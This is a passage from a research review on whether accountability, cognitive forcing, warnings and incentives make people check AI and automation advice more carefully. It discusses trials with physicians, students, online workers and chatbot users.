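Another way to make people engage with the evidence is to have them reach their own answer before they see the aid's, which researchers call a cognitive forcing technique. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it in a randomised trial with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

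Participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had edited the recommendations to imitate a system that was breaking down. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

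Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened and gave an answer before they saw the recommendation. They could then listen again and change their answer. This second group had to form their own view before they could copy the system.

| Final answers that were correct | Share |
|---|---|
| Both groups, first ten recordings (system 90% right) | 81% |
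| Both groups, last ten recordings (system always wrong) | 58% |
| Saw the recommendation first, last ten recordings | 65% |
| Judged first, last ten recordings | 52% |

Judging first did not improve performance. In the last ten recordings, participants who judged first did worse than the others, though a rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the gap could be due to chance.

Each recording had only two possible answers, so every wrong answer in the last ten matched the system's. Participants who judged first ended up agreeing with a false recommendation 48% of the time. Some of these errors were their own, because heart sounds can be hard to classify. But from the second set of recordings onwards, their final answers were worse than their first ones, so the advice was in effect leading them to abandon correct diagnoses. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the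 accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly during the session.

### Why a doctor might give way

Participants had some reason to change a correct answer, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly and believes that the system gets 96% right. If their errors are unrelated, the system should be right about 86% of the time when the two disagree, so the doctor would do better to accept the system's answer.

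The number of disagreements was a better clue that the system was failing than any single disagreement. With these illustrative figures, the doctor and the system would disagree on about two recordings out of ten if the system was working, and on eight if it was always wrong. Doctors who had already recorded an answer were well placed to notice this, but few did. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, a third of those who had judged first said they had noticed, compared with 42% of those who had seen the recommendation first.

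Participants seem to have doubted themselves. Among those who judged before seeing the system's advice, confidence in their initial answers fell during the session, even though those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement rather than the AI.

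This looks like a different problem from the one in AutoCAMS. The students who misreported the nitrogen flow apparently had not taken in the evidence, while a doctor who first classified a heart sound correctly had taken in the evidence but then gave it too little weight. Heart sounds are also more ambiguous than flow readings, so a doctor can more easily believe they misheard.

The trial simplified medical work. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and many had little experience, although experience did not affect the results. A real system is unlikely to go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, but doctors who have used a system for months would also be more familiar with its normal advice.

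Relying less on the system would not have solved everything, because participants were already rejecting some good advice when it worked well. In the first ten recordings, they were right 81% of the time, while the system alone would have been right 90% of the time. Once the system had failed, they followed too much bad advice.

### How much can accountability add?

Accountability can increase checking without improving detection by the same amount. Suppose an aid gives 100 wrong recommendations and people completely check 50 of them. If a complete check catches 69% of mistakes, the maximum possible in the first AutoCAMS experiment, they catch about 35. If accountability raises the number of complete checks to 80, they catch about 55, so the 30 extra checks catch only about 20 more mistakes.

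The extra checks could also be worse than the ones people would have made anyway, especially if people make them mainly to have something to tell the interviewer. If they caught only a third of the mistakes, 30 extra checks of wrong advice would catch 10 more mistakes.

On the other hand, expecting an interview might make people read the instruments more attentively as well as more often. The students who had to justify their accuracy in the 2000 experiment made fewer errors, so they probably weren't checking just to look diligent. Researchers could test whether accountability improves attention by applying the method from the second AutoCAMS experiment to accountable and nonaccountable participants, stopping them immediately after a decision and asking what each reading had shown.

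A student who expects to be asked which readings they opened can prepare by clicking on all of them. To answer "What was the nitrogen flow, and what should it have been if the diagnosis was right?", they also have to remember the reading and know what value to expect.

Even this question might not help a doctor who has heard a heart murmur correctly and then begins to doubt it. Overriding a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may be harder to defend in an interview than following it, so accountability could make the doctor more likely to follow the system's wrong advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can use monitoring tools to look for malfunctions across many patients. They would have a better chance of spotting a pattern that most participants missed in 40 recordings.

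## Have later experiments, including those with AI advice, found the same effect?

Experiments since 2000 have found that accountability can change how people work with automation, but hardly any have measured whether it makes them check more. The clearest test with AI advice, an experiment on choosing job applicants, found no significant increase in checking among people who read that they were responsible for the decision. None of the later experiments closely repeated the simulated-flight experiment, in which students checked more when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance, so they don't overturn its result.

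Four studies tested accountability or responsibility directly by giving only some participants a message. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, used a combat simulation. Wilkins used a hospital management game, and *Check the box!* used a task of selecting job applicants. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments on marketing and customer service tasks.

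| Experiment | What the more accountable participants expected | To whom they would answer | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat simulation | To be accountable for what they did | A researcher posing as an authority figure | Errors |
| Hospital game | To justify their strategies in an interview | A subject-matter expert | Sharing and scores |
| Job applicants | To answer questions about their reasoning | Nobody in particular | Checking and choices |
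| Service tasks | To justify their decisions before the work went out | Their manager | Acceptance of wrong AI output, and self-ratings |

### An unreliable aid in a combat simulation

Shah and Bliss gave 52 undergraduates an automated aid for a simulated combat identification task, where a mistake can mean firing on one's own side or missing an enemy. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, as we would expect if they often followed it. This difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

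Accountable students may have relied more on their own judgement, since people who judge every target for themselves should do about equally well whichever aid they have. But Shah and Bliss measured errors, so we can't tell whether these students compared the aid's advice with what they saw or ignored it. The gap could also have closed because students with the better aid got worse, for instance by rejecting good advice. Shah and Bliss interpret their result more favourably, as a sign that accountability may offset the harm from unreliable automation.

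Both aids were much less reliable than the one in W/PANES, which gave the right directive about 94% of the time. Using the earlier illustrative times for checks and errors, a four-second check would save an average of 32 seconds with the 60% aid and 16 seconds with the 80% aid. Checking was probably well worth the effort in both groups, and accountability may have helped by correcting obvious neglect. Accountability might help less with an aid that is nearly always right.

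The experiment was also small. If Shah and Bliss divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had 13 people. With groups that size, an experiment can reliably detect a change in the gap only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one they observed.

### An interview without an authority figure

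Wilkins tested whether accountability would still work if nobody with authority was in the room, so the researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study. Half of the 40 students read a single line in their training slides saying they would have to justify their strategies to an expert afterwards, which is a form of process accountability.

That line seems to have led students to share more staff with their computer partner. Those who expected the interview gave the partner an average of 13.9 doctors, nurses and surgeons during the game, compared with 9.25 among those who believed that the computer was not saving any data. As a result, the partner treated more patients (58.0 against 53.2), while the students treated fewer in their own hospital. The combined totals were nearly the same, at 137.6 and 135.8.

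Wilkins takes the sharing as evidence that accountable students were more engaged with the system as a whole. The students may also have thought that generosity would be easy to defend in an interview. Sharing was a reasonable strategy in any case, because the computer partner returned favours. The game can't show whether accountability increases checking, because the partner never recommended anything a student could verify.

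Wilkins provides some evidence that the prospect of an interview alone can change behaviour, with no authority figure nearby. However, it compared 11 outcomes and found significant differences in three: sharing and the two hospitals' scores. These are closely connected, because giving away a surgeon helps one hospital and holds back the other, so they amount to roughly one finding.

Wilkins also expected accountable students to find the game more demanding, reasoning that more engaged people put in more mental effort. The thesis cited a 2018 manuscript by Salehi and Chiou on accountability, social loafing and cooperation between people and computer agents, which was still in preparation. None of Wilkins's six workload ratings differed significantly between the groups. Both works came from one university and Chiou supervised the thesis, so they are not independent confirmations.

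### Does it help to tell people they are responsible?

The 93 participants in *Check the box!* were mostly psychology students playing human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three mistakes in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

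Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles. The profiles led to pages on education, abilities and personality, and then to transcripts of the applicants answering a chatbot's questions about their personality.

All participants learned how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings by checking all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. This group also read that they were obliged to verify the ratings, were responsible for the selection, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. These instructions were therefore slightly more than a reminder of responsibility, although the researchers never asked the questions.

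| Average per participant | Basic information | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job: detailed profile pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Second job: chatbot transcripts opened | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Second job: seconds spent on transcripts | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| First job: suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Second job: suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

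The warned group checked significantly more than the group with basic information on the first three measures, but the responsibility group did not. The warning didn't improve every kind of checking, however. In the first job, the warned group opened more detailed pages but spent about half as long on the main profile pages, though the overall test of time was not significant. In the second job, they put their extra effort into reading the chatbot transcripts, where they could not have found the planted mistakes.

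This may be why neither message led to significantly better choices. The task was also fairly easy. All groups chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so there wasn't much room for improvement. Across all participants, those who looked more closely at the profiles tended to choose better (correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.49).

Responsibility may have increased checking as much as the warning did. The responsibility group opened about 2.2 more detailed pages than the group with basic information, but the plausible range runs from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, which includes the warning's effect of 6.9 more pages. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the warned group and the responsibility group could be due to chance.

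When asked whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, participants in the responsibility group averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the group with basic information. But according to the computer logs, their checking did not increase significantly. An employer who surveyed staff after a similar reminder might easily conclude, wrongly, that it had worked.

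### Why a reminder is weaker than a demand for justification

People who are only reminded that they are responsible have nothing to prepare for. They can sincerely agree that the decision is theirs, glance at the ratings and feel that they have done their duty. They also have less reason to criticize their own reasoning in advance, because they have no listener in mind. If they have to tell a manager why they chose one applicant over another, they need reasons, and they may have to open the profiles to find them.

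The responsibility group in *Check the box!* was told to expect questions, but only in one sentence after a passage about the law. That sentence didn't mention an interviewer or any consequence of a poor answer. Students who had signed up for an experiment could reasonably have expected an ordinary questionnaire. They could also have explained their reasoning by citing the dashboard's rating, an easy but weak justification.

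*Check the box!* offers two other explanations. One is that process accountability improves performance but outcome accountability does not. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because questions about reasoning concern the process. The other is that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so an extra message adds little. This is more plausible, and it could also apply to the airline pilots who did not respond to accountability instructions.

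Both groups read an instruction to verify the ratings, so that instruction can't explain why the warned group checked more. The warning gave that group reason to expect errors, while the law gave the responsibility group reason to care about the applicants but not to suspect the dashboard.

Other research on warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) concludes from three experiments in a medical setting that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies of people using AI systems that sometimes give false answers, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic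 advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

### Service employees and "AI complacency"

Le and Kunz studied "AI complacency", their term for employees deliberately neglecting to check AI output. About 1,370 people took part online, including 160 retail workers. They imagined themselves in a job, read the relevant facts and then decided whether to use text that an AI system had supposedly written.

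In the first experiment, the text was four social media posts for a clothes shop. One post wrongly listed the shop as open 24 hours a day, and another offered free shipping on every order, although only orders above $50 qualified. In later experiments, the AI system's errors included leaving a missing charger out of a refund request and drawing up a schedule without the break a doctor had requested.

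The high-accountability group read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit their work to their manager and justify their decisions. The low-accountability group read that they only had to do basic checks and that the work would go out without review. This setup is much closer to an ordinary workplace than a flight simulation is, and closer to a real demand for justification than the message in *Check the box!*.

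Le and Kunz's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that a lack of accountability is the main driver of AI complacency. They randomly assigned people to the two groups, but their main analyses use how accountable each person reported feeling instead of comparing the groups, which loses the main advantage of an experiment. As with the pilots, conscientious people may both feel more accountable and accept fewer mistakes.

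People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and people who rated themselves as more complacent accepted more of the wrong output. In the first three experiments, felt accountability had no significant relationship with accepting mistakes once Le and Kunz controlled for complacency. The case for a link between accountability and accepting mistakes therefore depends on the complacency ratings, which came from the same people in the same session.

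Even if these relationships are entirely causal, the effect on decisions could be modest. In the first experiment, felt accountability averaged 6.07 in the high group and 5.63 in the low group. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, that difference would lead people to accept the post about opening hours about two more times per 100 judgments. In an experiment about a car dealership's email, the instructions had a much larger effect on how accountable people felt (6.32 against 3.56), and the same calculation gives about seven more acceptances per 100. Both estimates cover only the effect through complacency and assume that people accept wrong output about half the time.

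Also, some of the people who accepted a mistake may not have been complacent. Le and Kunz told the low-accountability group that basic verification was enough, so people in that group who checked lightly were following instructions. Others may have compared a post with the facts and still missed the contradiction, as some students did in the spacecraft simulation. The researchers did not track whether people went back to the facts before deciding, so they can't tell who skipped the check and who checked but missed the mistake.

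The experiments also can't show which part of the message mattered, because the message always combined the order to verify, the manager's review and the need to justify. A review could reduce checking if employees think the manager will catch any mistakes. To separate the effects of review and justification, researchers would need one group that expects a review but no questions, and another that expects questions but no review.

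### When work is heavy, and when results count

The experiment with the refund request also varied how detailed the refund procedure was and how much other urgent work participants had. Low felt accountability was clearly related to complacency only when the procedure was detailed and participants were busy. In the other three combinations, the relationship could have been zero. This suggests that accountability matters most when people have the strongest reasons to skip a check, but the combined effect was only just statistically significant.

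The last experiment compared outcome and process accountability. A diagnostic report suggested that a customer's television had an internal defect, which the warranty covered, but the AI system's letter attributed the problem to the customer's home electricity supply. Half of the participants read that their employer would evaluate them on whether they followed its claims procedure, whatever the outcome. The other half read that results such as customer satisfaction would count.

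Participants who were more complacent were also more inclined to trust wrong output, but only if their employer evaluated them on procedure. Le and Kunz therefore recommend holding employees accountable for outcomes, whereas laboratory studies usually find that process accountability works better. Patil and colleagues had already suggested that people may follow an official procedure mechanically, which might explain the difference. For example, an employee who has completed every step of a claims review can feel thorough without asking whether the letter is right.

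The result does not fully support the recommendation, however. Outcome accountability weakened the relationship between complacency and the inclination to trust wrong output, but it did not significantly reduce that inclination overall. Among people of average complacency, those held accountable for outcomes were, if anything, slightly more inclined to trust wrong output.

### What a bonus and an extra step did

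Some of the best related evidence comes from a much larger experiment on checking AI output, although participants didn't have to justify anything. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to review figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each person saw ten tables and, for each one, could accept the figure or flag it as wrong.

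The researchers randomly varied whether workers could earn a bonus for accuracy, whether they had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, and whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The third variation tested whether first impressions of the system would last.

The 2026 version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that neither the bonus nor the early suggestions made a meaningful difference to performance. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that an accuracy goal may be enough to make people check, without any interview. Here, an accuracy goal with money attached did not help. But these workers had only one task, and getting the figures right was obviously the point of it, so they learned much less from an accuracy goal than a student who is also steering an aircraft symbol would.

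Other forms of payment can work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment with 180 people in which "dynamic" incentives reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved the combined performance of people and AI. It also found that static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance. Accountability could have a similar problem if people learn what satisfies the interviewer.

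The extra typing had a clearer effect in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures. Workers who had to type in the right figure after finding a mistake made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The typing didn't slow their search, but it made finding a mistake less welcome because it meant more work. Workers may have noticed errors and let them pass, or they may have stopped looking carefully. Beck and colleagues measured only corrections, so they couldn't tell which happened.

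Beck and colleagues mention having to give a justification as one of the burdens that can push people towards the easier answer. If a bank requires written reasons only from staff who override an AI system, agreeing with the system becomes the easy choice. Staff would then be formally more accountable but less likely to correct the system. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases would avoid this, though none of these experiments tested it.

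Workers' existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. Sceptics caught more mistakes, and those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers surveyed attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced the answers. In a small accountability experiment, one group may happen to contain more sceptics, which could skew the result.

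### Do people in experiments simply not care?

If participants in laboratory experiments have little reason to try, accountability may look more useful there than it would be at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias it found could come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Five of the studies in which it found the bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

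If so, an interview would help students by giving them a reason to care, but would help less with employees who already care. But experts also know more than online workers, so they may catch mistakes simply because they recognise them. Having a stake isn't enough either, since the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing a realistic task.

### When do people verify chatbot answers?

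Many people now get advice from chatbots with nobody supervising them. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it.

| Kind of output | Share who say they always verify it |
|---|---|
| Factual content | 68.0% |
| Numbers | 51.6% |
| Work-related output | 47.7% |
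| Creative ideas | 36.6% |

Work-related output doesn't top the list, which is weak evidence against the idea that people check mainly because they might have to answer to someone. The evidence is weak because the categories overlap and 70% of the respondents were students. People may check facts and numbers because they find them easier to look up, or because they think chatbots often get them wrong.

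Respondents who trusted chatbots more were about as likely as others to say they checked (the correlation was 0.01). This goes against the view that overtrust is the main reason people don't check. But when Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, so people who trust chatbots more may check slightly less.

The greenhouse gas experiment, in which people who favoured automation caught fewer mistakes, seems to conflict with Pyae's survey. But Pyae asked people a single question about whether they check, whereas Beck and colleagues counted the mistakes people caught. Trusting people might check as often as others but decide sooner that nothing is wrong. Or they might overstate how often they check. The survey did not observe anyone checking, and the responsibility group in *Check the box!* showed how far people's accounts can differ from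 the logs.

Blanchard and colleagues find the same gap in the wider research on wrong AI answers. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. The studies mostly varied features of the AI's answer, such as whether it cited sources, and none is listed as varying whether users had to justify themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with, but experiments with AI advice have so far provided little direct support for this.

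Court cases show that accountability doesn't guarantee checking. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for submitting AI-generated documents with invented citations, treating these as failures to verify. Lawyers know that a judge and an opponent will read what they file, and looking up a case is not difficult. But we hear only about the lawyers who were caught, so we can't tell from these cases how many others checked because they expected that scrutiny.

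### Experiments on blame and audits

Two further experiments connect accountability with reliance on algorithms. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare decisions about a company's reporting, where accountability is higher, with decisions about its operations. They vary whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm, and whether people know that the adviser is highly but not perfectly accurate. They reason that more accountable people examine advice more critically and so pay more attention to its imperfections. Since people tend to punish algorithms more than humans for errors, accountability could make them rely less on an algorithm even when it is very accurate.

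*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial, due to run until December 2027, in which people forecast product demand with an AI tool. In the first experiment, some participants learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is. The second separates three aspects of accountability: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool. Each experiment will have about 400 participants in five groups. The design should help separate effects that the service experiments combined.

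The main outcome is weight on advice, which is how far people move from their first forecast towards the tool's. Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees that the tool predicts 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People can give advice less weight because they checked it and found a problem, or because they don't want to be blamed for following it. To tell these reasons apart, Dharanikota and Ilango could hide the product data until participants click on it, then record whether participants look at it again after seeing the tool's forecast.
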